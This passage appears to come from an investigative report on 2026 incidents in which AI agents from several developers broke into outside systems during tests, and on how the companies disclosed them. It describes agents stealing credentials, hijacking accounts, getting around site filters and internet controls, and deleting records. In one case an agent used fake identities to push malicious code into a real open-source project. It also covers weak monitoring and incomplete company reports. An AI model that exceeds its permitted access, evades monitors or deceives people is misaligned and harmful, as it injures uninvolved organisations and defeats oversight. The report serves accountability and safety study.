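Some of the agents' labels are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's wording. La Opinión lists files called "hack.rb" and "evil.rb", and Willison quotes a comment in which an agent described its code as malicious. These labels are weak evidence of intent, since a model may have learned them from examples of test code, but they would have alerted anyone who read the packages.

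RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts succeeded. Its staff confirmed to the researchers that the method could have worked, but only if a user with the right version of the software had logged in through the right server within the hour. Adlam cites a review by Aaron Patterson, one of Ruby's core developers, as a further reason for doubt. When the agents' code failed to find somebody else's key, it used one already in the package, so a successful upload doesn't show that the agents had stolen anything.

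The theft probably failed, although the lack of evidence that it succeeded means less than it usually would. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026), which addressed the flaw in July without mentioning agents, explained that the site's logs go back only a short time. Anything a thief does with a key is also recorded under the owner's name. RubyGems therefore cancelled every key of the affected type rather than rely on its logs.

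The agents tried to use this flaw eight weeks before anyone reported it to RubyGems. Luke Marshall of Truffle Security did so on 6 July, and RubyGems fixed it three days later. OpenAI could have warned RubyGems in May if someone had been reading the agents' work.

OpenAI's statement omits the attempted theft and the four days without new registrations. This concealed little, since the researchers had already published both facts. OpenAI may not have had time to check the finding about the keys, and it promised to keep investigating, but it could have said that it was looking into the attempted theft. By calling the tasks benign and not mentioning the methods, OpenAI played down what mattered most to RubyGems and its users.

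### Whether OpenAI knew about RubyGems

The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison saw two possible explanations and thought both were bad. Either OpenAI had been unable to find the attack in its records, even after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it had found it and decided not to contact RubyGems.

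The available evidence favours the first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters article, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's staff realised their agents were responsible only after Nightingale had found the activity. Anonymous sources may not know what every team in a company knew. But Reuters' sources had said that OpenAI kept the wiki case quiet, so they don't seem to always defend the company.

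If the sources are right, OpenAI did not conceal the RubyGems attack, but its review missed something that should have been fairly easy to find. Reading all the stored records takes months, but searching them for one website's name should be much faster. The technical press had covered the attack since 12 May, and SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* had reported that the target seemed to be RubyGems itself. Kitts and colleagues also found that agents had used Ruby packages in attacking OpenAI's own package server, which might have given the company's investigators a reason to look at RubyGems.

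A third possibility, between Willison's two, is that an employee saw in May that agents were uploading packages but did not connect this with the attack in the news. OpenAI's records might show whether anyone opened the relevant transcripts before September, but outsiders cannot check them.

### Two hijacked accounts at Hugging Face

Wiedermann-Möller later found traces of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face from two months before the July break-in. He told Reuters that agents had hijacked the accounts of two users and, from 13 May or earlier, had uploaded files in odd formats to Hugging Face through them. He and other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing the network for a way in, but stressed that they had no evidence of a breach.

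OpenAI had disclosed part of this. Its August report described the theft of one Hugging Face user's credential, which an agent had used to reach a biology-related file. When Reuters asked about the new finding, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face of the activity Wiedermann-Möller had flagged.

These answers don't fit together very well. If the August report had covered everything, there would have been nothing new to tell Hugging Face. The researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go beyond what the report described. The difference matters because an agent that borrows a password to get one file is cheating on its task, while agents that test a company's servers for weaknesses may be preparing to break in. OpenAI may not have known about the probing in August, and Pusateri did not say whether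 it had.

Two outside experts agreed with the attribution. Tom Hegel, a threat researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Von Arx called the hacking a clear warning sign. Hegel's opinion is more independent, since Von Arx had already built on Wiedermann-Möller's work in the RubyGems report. Both compared patterns of behaviour without access to OpenAI's records, though Pusateri's reply did not dispute that the agents were OpenAI's.

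Wiedermann-Möller believes that OpenAI could have prevented the July break-in by catching this behaviour in May. That is possible, but OpenAI saw several warnings before July and let the agents carry on, so one more might not have changed anything. Telling Hugging Face promptly would have been more useful, because Hugging Face could have looked for other hijacked accounts and watched for similar files, whatever OpenAI did about its own tests.

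### What a search of public traces misses

The volunteers could find these agents because the agents had written on public sites that keep what people post. RubyGems kept packages that anyone could study, and DSE Wiki saves every edit of more than 64 characters, though some deleted pages are permanently lost.

An agent that only reads a website usually leaves traces in the server's logs, which the owner rarely publishes. But Vanderbilt University had a public statistics page, which showed that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff could read some of their queries there. On most sites, only the owner could have noticed these requests, and might have mistaken them for ordinary automated traffic.

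The searches are also much better at finding OpenAI's agents than anyone else's. Wiedermann-Möller began with the names and phrases of agents that turned out to be OpenAI's, so he was likely to find more of OpenAI's agents. Another developer's agents could have done just as much and gone unnoticed because they did not name themselves after their developer. The number of sites in the volunteers' lists therefore can't show that OpenAI controls its agents worse than its competitors do.

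Kitts and colleagues say they do not know why the agents chose RubyGems or whether the plan worked, because only OpenAI has the agents' reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, the reviewers needed the agents' reasoning to establish the motive.

The most serious acts may be the hardest to find with this method. An agent that enters a private system and copies data need not post anything in public, so people searching the web for odd names would not find it. In June, while the volunteers' best evidence was accumulating on DSE Wiki, an OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare statistics portal. The Australian government learned of it from OpenAI.

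## How the Australian and US governments learned of agents in their systems

Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into its statistics portal only from an e-mail that OpenAI sent about four weeks after recording the event internally. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Later in September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also misbehaved on US government and United Nations websites, though they seem to have obtained much less there.

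### What the agent reached in the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an unreleased model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California, so both dates appear in accounts.

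IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. The model also examined source code. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. Australian officials gave a better reason to believe this, because it doesn't depend on how well OpenAI read its own logs. They said the portal holds only aggregate figures and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

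In its e-mail of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any credentials. But on 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have found this out in between, or the e-mail may have meant only certain kinds of credentials. Either way, the agency's staff began their investigation with an assurance that OpenAI later contradicted. They need to know which credentials the model accessed to decide which passwords and keys to replace.

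OpenAI named three more Australian bodies in its apology. Its agents used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and got configuration details and job logs from a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales. They apparently got only public material from the Institute of Health and Welfare. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that OpenAI later added the New South Wales parks service, where a model researching wildfires had worked out details of a database that the service had not meant to expose. OpenAI says none of its agents accessed individual medical or crime records.

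### Four weeks at OpenAI and nine days in Canberra

The agent broke in on 18 June, and OpenAI apparently did not know for the first 55 days. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI found the break-in in its own records, so it detected the break-in and identified the source at the same time. It did not notify Services Australia for another 29 days, until 10 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the case public in New York on 23 September.

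OpenAI sent its e-mail at 2.42 am, Australian time, to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The company wrote that it was reporting "a security vulnerability" and offered a briefing.

The framing of OpenAI's e-mail probably did more harm than its tone, which TechRadar mocked. OpenAI explained that one of its models had made the server carry out instructions, but a busy reader could have taken the message for a routine report of a software flaw. The agency's head of information security told colleagues on 14 September about "a potential vulnerability", and his team confirmed the flaw the next day. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about the incident until nine days after the e-mail.

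Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, telling reporters, "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). His complaint is fair, but OpenAI was not responsible for how long the news took to get from Services Australia to his office. He also promised to investigate why government systems had missed the breach. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. They had good reason to wait while technicians secured the portal, but like OpenAI, they also cared about who announced it first.

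### What Kwon told the committee

Kwon appeared before Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon opened with an apology and admitted that OpenAI's response was "not good enough". The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

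Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. When committee members also asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said people at OpenAI had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

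The second answer explains the choice of inbox fairly well. The first is less persuasive because, after four weeks of checking, the e-mail still included a statement about credentials that did not hold up. OpenAI could also have sent a two-line warning in August and the details later. Kwon conceded this when he said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

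He told the committee that OpenAI now notifies affected parties at once and monitors training in real time, with an alarm if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. As evidence, he said that the week before, the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the 48 hours started at the hack or at its discovery. If it was the hack, an agent got into another system after OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models on 25 September.

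Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases. The committee was no better able to check this claim than Kwon's answers.

On 23 November, the minister for government services tabled in Parliament almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that Senator Fatima Payman had asked for. They revealed much of what officials and OpenAI had told each other in private. The 12 August date appears in a timeline that Information Age built from these documents. OpenAI had publicly said only "mid-August".

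The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies and began considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. Albanese softened his tone after OpenAI's apology. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) paraphrased him as saying the company had been "very constructive and open" since the disclosure. In late November the parliamentary committee made 46 recommendations. ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026) highlights those on payment for creators, power for data centres and people's control over their own likeness.

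Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* reports that the Australian government is also considering a dedicated AI safety body and criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain violations, both planned for 2027. The government would have to decide what counts as negligence and how to enforce the law against a company based abroad. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting because it would set clear expectations.

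### What OpenAI was announcing meanwhile

OpenAI made several major announcements while the Medicare case was moving from its security team to the Australian public.

| 2026 | The Medicare case | OpenAI's public acts |
|---|---|---|
| 12–31 August | Security team has documented the break-in by 12 August | Technical report on Hugging Face, 26 August |
| 1–10 September | E-mail to Services Australia, 10 September | Astra rollout, 3 September; admission of the wiki case and promise of a disclosure framework, 5 September |
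| 11–20 September | Agency confirms the flaw, 15 September; prime minister's office hears about four days later | Disclosure procedure and six newly disclosed incidents, 16 September |
| 21–30 September | Albanese makes the case public, 23 September | Disclosure about US government sites and pause in training, 25 September; apology to Australia, 28 September |

The overlap does not prove that the announcements delayed the notification, or that the Medicare case affected the announcements. OpenAI was still working through its stored records and had many other organisations to notify, which may explain the timing of the e-mail. The people who prepared the August report or the Astra launch may not have known about the Australian case. Messages showing that someone held the e-mail back until after the launch would settle whether the launch delayed the notification, as would a log showing that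 staff were still checking the facts until 9 September.

Fortune reported on 7 September that Representative Pat Ryan wrote that he and his fellow Democrat Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. Casar had sent OpenAI a letter on 10 August, and the company replied on 31 August. If the letter included that question, OpenAI declined to answer it at least 19 days after its security team learned about the Medicare portal, though whoever drafted the reply may not have known.

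### US government sites and the pause in training

On Friday 25 September, two days after Albanese spoke in New York, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer on US federal websites. Agents looking up information there had gone beyond their instructions. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys that gave access to government data, though OpenAI says they gathered only public information. In another case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

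The Commission said that "no nonpublic information was accessed", and the Department of Education found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but the claim is consistent with the department's statement, since a failed attempt might have no impact.

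OpenAI warned the agencies involved, but the newspaper doesn't give the dates of the warnings, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI told the US government any faster than it had told the Australian government.

A few hours after this disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again. It had also halted development after the Hugging Face break-in.

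Despite what the timing and the newspaper's headline suggest, Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to a new escape rather than to the summer incidents on government sites. It reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot.

The agent escaped after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its controls, which makes the pause more worrying as evidence about those controls. Pausing was still a costly and sensible step. But OpenAI alone decides when the new safeguards are good enough to resume, and it did not commit to a test that outsiders could check.

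### The United Nations data portal

Rowan Howard-Jones, an engineer outside OpenAI, used data from Transluce to study visits to a public statistics portal run by UN Trade and Development. He counted more than 16,000 visits by agents between 13 April and 19 June. He thought it highly likely that the agents were OpenAI's but could not confirm it (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*).

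The agents were looking for public information. When the site's filter began to block them, they got around it and came to rely on a method that the site's operators had not allowed. Alex Stamos, who lectures on cybersecurity at Stanford, called this "borderline for what I would call hacking", as quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI AI agents bombarded the United Nations with aggressive tactics*. A UN spokeswoman said that the site had kept working and that no confidential information was compromised, but called the episode "an extremely worrying fundamental breakdown in AI containment".

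OpenAI replied that it was looking into the findings and had offered to brief the UN. This suggests that the UN learned about the agents from the researchers or journalists before OpenAI contacted it, though the company may have been in touch earlier. The last recorded visit came within about a day of the Medicare break-in and three days before the agents' activity on the German wiki stopped. All of these agents were looking up public information, so they may have been part of the same training effort.

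### What a government can demand

Howard-Jones could publish his findings and ask OpenAI to respond, but he could not make it answer. A parliamentary committee can summon witnesses and question them in public. Kwon admitted under such questioning that Australia might never have found the breach. These powers are weaker against a foreign company. OpenAI chose to send Kwon, and Australia would have struggled to enforce a summons against Altman in California.

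Governments can also demand records, and they own the logs of their own systems that agents enter. Services Australia could examine its own server, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and intelligence agency, whereas the volunteers who traced the wiki agents had only what the agents had left in public. But the e-mails tabled in November came from the government's records. Investigators would need OpenAI's internal messages to learn who at the company read about the Medicare incident in August and why nobody wrote to the Australian government until September.

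A government can also publish over a developer's objection. OpenAI could remove text from METR and Redwood's review, but not from Albanese's announcement or the documents his minister tabled. There is no sign that OpenAI objected to either, but the power still matters because a private company in the same position might well have asked OpenAI not to name it.

Individual legislators have much less power. Casar had asked OpenAI to release the agents' logs, and on 31 August the company replied by referring him to its Black Hat talk, which was already public. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the answer "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had still not released the logs. He could not force the company to release them, because a member of Congress normally needs a committee to issue a subpoena.

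## How Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins during their tests

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases and found three within a day. Meta and Google soon learned that their models had also broken into outside companies, in tests that the same firm, Irregular, had set up. Anthropic published its cases within a week of finding them. Meta confirmed its case on the day a news site reported it, and Google waited seven weeks to disclose its own, until a newspaper asked about it.

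### Anthropic's search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an unusually exact timeline. The company started its review on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. That day it found transcripts in which its model Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

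Anthropic therefore tried to tell the affected organisations first, but by 30 July it had reached only two of the three. Neither had noticed the activity. Later in the same post Anthropic wrote that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", although it could not yet have known this about the third. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) repeated the broader claim and added that Anthropic declined to name the companies.

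The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, and Anthropic had wrongly told them in the prompt that they had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, one of which gave the model a way into a security company. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

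Anthropic described its review as proactive. It started the review without waiting for a victim to complain, but only after a competitor's scandal. In a 2 September letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) observed that the earliest of the three cases dated from April and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. This criticism is fair, because Anthropic was unaware of the cases mainly because it had not looked for them. It had kept the transcripts all along and found the cases in two days of searching.

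Casar also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions, including whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen odd network traffic before 23 July. Anthropic had written that neither company knew about the open connection until the review. That doesn't rule out the possibility that someone saw strange traffic without understanding its cause, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. The network logs, and a record of who was supposed to read them, would help answer the question.

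### What Anthropic changed and what it corrected

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, in which it admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring tightening security elsewhere but had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Staff had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but the company had generally only run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

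Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and had briefly paused its own. It had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still off. Before restarting the tests, it installed a monitor that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model probes its surroundings aggressively or unexpectedly gets internet access.

It also asked outside testers to keep models off the internet by default, to verify this before each evaluation and to check that every challenge has a solution. It asked them to word limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If the description is false, Claude could take it as a reason to think that everything it reaches is simulated. These are sensible rules for preventing break-ins, but none sets a deadline for testers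 to tell the developer or the victim about one.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. Anthropic's July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first automated scan flagged. Anthropic found no further case of similar or worse severity.

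Anthropic still wrote of three incidents on 31 August. It says it found the missing transcripts in August, but it has not said which day it recognised the fourth break-in. It may have known by 31 August, or it may still have been reading the transcripts. Casar had asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents, and he did not get a full answer.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it conceded that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the PyPI run one piece at a time, and those copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos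 5 had clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. When the researchers edited the transcript to make the internet look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stayed away from the real PyPI only when they told it outright that the target was live.

In July, the research model's behavior had seemed reassuring because it had stopped the attack by itself. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack more often than not. The company now thinks the first result may have been luck.

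A less prominent correction may matter more to one of the victims. According to an overview graphic in the September assessment, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post mentions the credentials and the database but no deletion. Anthropic was in a hurry to publish and may not have read the four transcripts closely enough by 30 July, or it may have known about the deletion and left it out. Its 27 July message to the company would probably show whether it knew, because a victim needs to know what to restore.

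Even so, Anthropic published evidence against its own flattering account within two months, which few companies do. It also agreed to an outside investigation by METR on better terms than OpenAI had offered. METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

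### Meta's short statement

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. Earlier that day The Information had reported, citing sources, that a Meta model had breached a company's systems and altered the company's internal environment, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model internet access and that the model had then exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. He did not address the alleged alteration.

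Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta said it had learned of the break-in from Irregular. Irregular says it notified developers in late July, so Meta had probably known for about a week. An unfinished investigation could explain this short delay. It is unclear whether Meta would have published without the news report.

Griffin and Metz identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had recently released. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, notes that Meta's statement named neither the model nor the victim. Meta may have left out the victim as a courtesy, but customers had an interest in knowing whether they could buy the model. Meta promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" but gave no date.

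### Google's seven weeks

Google confirmed on Friday 18 September that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July, but Google disclosed nothing until The Wall Street Journal asked in the week of the confirmation. Google therefore didn't know about them before the end of July, but then decided not to publish.

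Google's stated reason was that the break-ins had caused no harm. The model had guessed a password in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. According to Google, it stopped each time after identifying the systems as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is poor because a company that runs a bug bounty invites the testing and sets the rules, whereas the three targets had not agreed to any testing. Google also learned what its model had done only about two months later.

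Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately". Jack Cable, who heads the security company Corridor, disagreed, saying that models were carrying out real cyberattacks outside their bounds. Stopping is better than carrying on as Opus 4.7 did. But Anthropic's reruns are a reason to be careful about crediting a model's judgement when it stops, and Google has not said whether it repeated the test.

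The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google says it informed the three companies and federal authorities, but declined to name the companies or the version of Gemini. Google gave no dates for these notifications. Adkins's statement, "We ensured the three entities were made aware", quoted in Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), doesn't make clear who contacted them. Irregular says that affected entities were notified during the investigation, but not by whom.

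If Google told the victims promptly, it did the most useful thing, and there is a case for its silence after that. Anthropic had already described the faulty environment, so a public disclosure by Google would have done little to help other companies defend themselves. But the public would have learned that a fourth developer had the same problem. While it stayed silent, Google looked better than its competitors. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described it as one of the only developers that had not disclosed such a breach.

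### Irregular's part

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023, works for the developers whose models it tests. Its tests also led to a break-in by an OpenAI model, which OpenAI disclosed on 4 August.

The companies describe the cause differently. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic referred to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said it would handle the repairs as if it were responsible. Irregular told The Wall Street Journal that internet access was unintentionally available. Sabin's unnamed source said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how these "typically internet-enabled" evaluations would run.

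If the source is right, the problem began before anyone configured a machine, because Anthropic was writing prompts for a sealed test while Irregular was supplying an open one. Neither company has published the written specification for the tests, which would show what each had asked for.

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said that his company fixed the fault the same day. He probably meant the day it found out, because Irregular's environment seems to have let models onto the internet for at least five months. Anthropic's cases began in January, and Casar's letter places the research model's break-in in June.

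Irregular has said its duties after that day were to notify the developers, contact affected parties and fix the fault. It also promised a paper on how to run such tests safely. It has not said that it had a duty to tell the public. On 5 August it said there were "no current open issues", although it had already told Google about the Gemini break-ins, which were not yet public. The statement may have been true, since Irregular had fixed the fault, but a reader could easily have concluded that there were no more cases.

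Irregular understandably left publication to its customers, since a testing firm that published break-ins against its customers' wishes would soon lose business. Contracts between testers and developers could require the tester to publish if the developer has not done so within, say, 30 days. Google's case would then have become public in August.

### The UK institute's own incident

AISI had its own incident as Anthropic was finishing its search. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran a cyber evaluation 122 times with seven models, switching off the filters that block misuse. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would. AISI found that in 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

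In the worst case, Mythos 5 mistook two software developers for part of the exercise. It spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into an open-source project that one of them maintained and used fake identities to press for approval, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of harm.

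AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff shut the runs down within about an hour. The bystander had probably noticed first, since the agent was still revising its code after the warning. AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, and none tried to escape, but nobody was watching their internet activity as it happened. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and it has scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, as reported in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

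AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. It included a technical paper with excerpts from the agent's reasoning, and admitted that it was uncertain how far the model knew it was dealing with real people. The report did not help AISI's reputation as a careful tester. Because AISI published so quickly, it is harder for a developer to argue that a useful first account takes months.

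Anthropic may also have missed a chance to warn AISI. It had identified the PyPI attack by 24 July, and AISI began testing the same model, Mythos 5, on the open internet the next day. In its July post Anthropic listed Irregular, the three organisations and PyPI among those it had told, but no other testers, though it may have warned AISI without saying so. If it did not, a warning that the model had just attacked real systems during a test might have led AISI to postpone its own test or watch it more closely.

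### Dates and gaps

"Late July" in the table is Irregular's date for telling the developers.

| | Anthropic, first three | Anthropic, fourth | Meta | Google | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | From April 2026 | January 2026 | Unknown | May 2026 | 25–28 July 2026 |
| Detection | 23–24 July | August or September; day unknown | Late July | Late July | 28 July |
| Attribution | 24 July | Same as detection | Late July | Late July | By 4 August |
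| Notification of affected parties | 27 July; one not reached by 30 July | Before publication; day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publication | 30 July | September | 5 August | 18 September | 4 August |
| Who found it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Irregular told Meta | Irregular told Google | A bystander saw the code; AISI's monitoring found the source |
| First to publish | Anthropic | Anthropic | The Information | The Wall Street Journal | AISI |
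| Affected party named | No | No | No | No | Apparently not |
| Not in the public account | Specification of the tests; Opus 4.7 and research model transcripts | In-depth analysis, which Anthropic left to METR | Date and extent of the damage | Gemini version, transcripts, dates of notification | When AISI contacted the two developers |

### Why the counts do not rank the companies

By the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of this kind, Google three and Meta one. Meta's lower count doesn't mean that its models are the safest.

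It is hard to decide what to count as one incident. Anthropic's first three incidents took place in six test runs, and the PyPI package alone ran on 15 systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, put all three under one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). AISI's report can likewise count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and Sol took two, but The Hacker News warns against using these figures to compare the models, because most of the actions came from one agent and AISI has not shown that it tested both models under matching conditions.

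How well a developer searches for break-ins affects the number it discloses even more. That number depends on how many tests the developer ran, how often a test led to a break-in, what share of the break-ins it found and what share of those it published. Of these, only the frequency of break-ins reveals much about safety. Suppose two developers each run 100,000 tests. One has 10 break-ins, finds nine and publishes all nine. The other has 40, finds eight and publishes two. Judged by published break-ins, the first looks more than four times as dangerous, although the second had four times as many break-ins.

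Anthropic's and Google's counts of disclosed incidents rose without any change in their models. Anthropic's went from three to four because it searched again, and Google's went from zero to three in a day because a newspaper called. Ranking developers by disclosed incidents would also punish those that look hardest and give them less reason to look next time.

Incident rates can be compared only if the tests were alike. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, which is almost 2,000 times as often. But AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Anthropic's total also left out the transcripts that contained the fourth case.

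To make counts comparable, developers would have to agree on a unit, for example each outside organisation that a model entered without permission, with failed attempts counted separately. They would have to publish how many runs they searched, from which months, how many had internet access and how many had safeguards switched off. An outsider would also need to measure how good each search was, perhaps by planting known cases in the records and seeing what share the developer found. Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents again, but this is a weak test because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. Someone would also have to check the published cases against records the developer doesn't control, such as those of victims and testing firms.

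Running the same test on every model avoids most of these problems. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of their training or because they can tell they are being tested. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's good results for Astra.

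Irregular may already have the best data for comparing developers, because models from four of them ran in its faulty environment, though nobody had planned to test how they behaved on the real internet. If Irregular published how many runs each developer had in that environment, how many reached the internet and how many of those ended in a break-in, readers could compare the companies without relying on how thoroughly each had searched its own records.

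## What employees and security researchers warned OpenAI about

Months before agents broke into Hugging Face, some OpenAI employees had complained about how the company monitored its tests. Others inside and outside the company had warned that an intruder could easily get at OpenAI's secrets.

### The e-mails about monitoring

On 29 September 2026, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed executives to say they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Straits Times reprinted the investigation as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), and DT Next also reprinted it.

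The Times viewed the employees' messages, so there is little doubt that they raised the concern. It is less clear whether the reporters read the executives' answer or heard about it from the employees. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to talk to the press. They also said that colleagues had spent months raising concerns about testing, and that managers dismissed each one or acted on it too slowly.

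The Times wrote that executives "ignored" the two employees, though by its own account the executives replied. If that account is accurate, the reply is more damaging than silence would have been, because it means the executives understood the concern and put the release date first.

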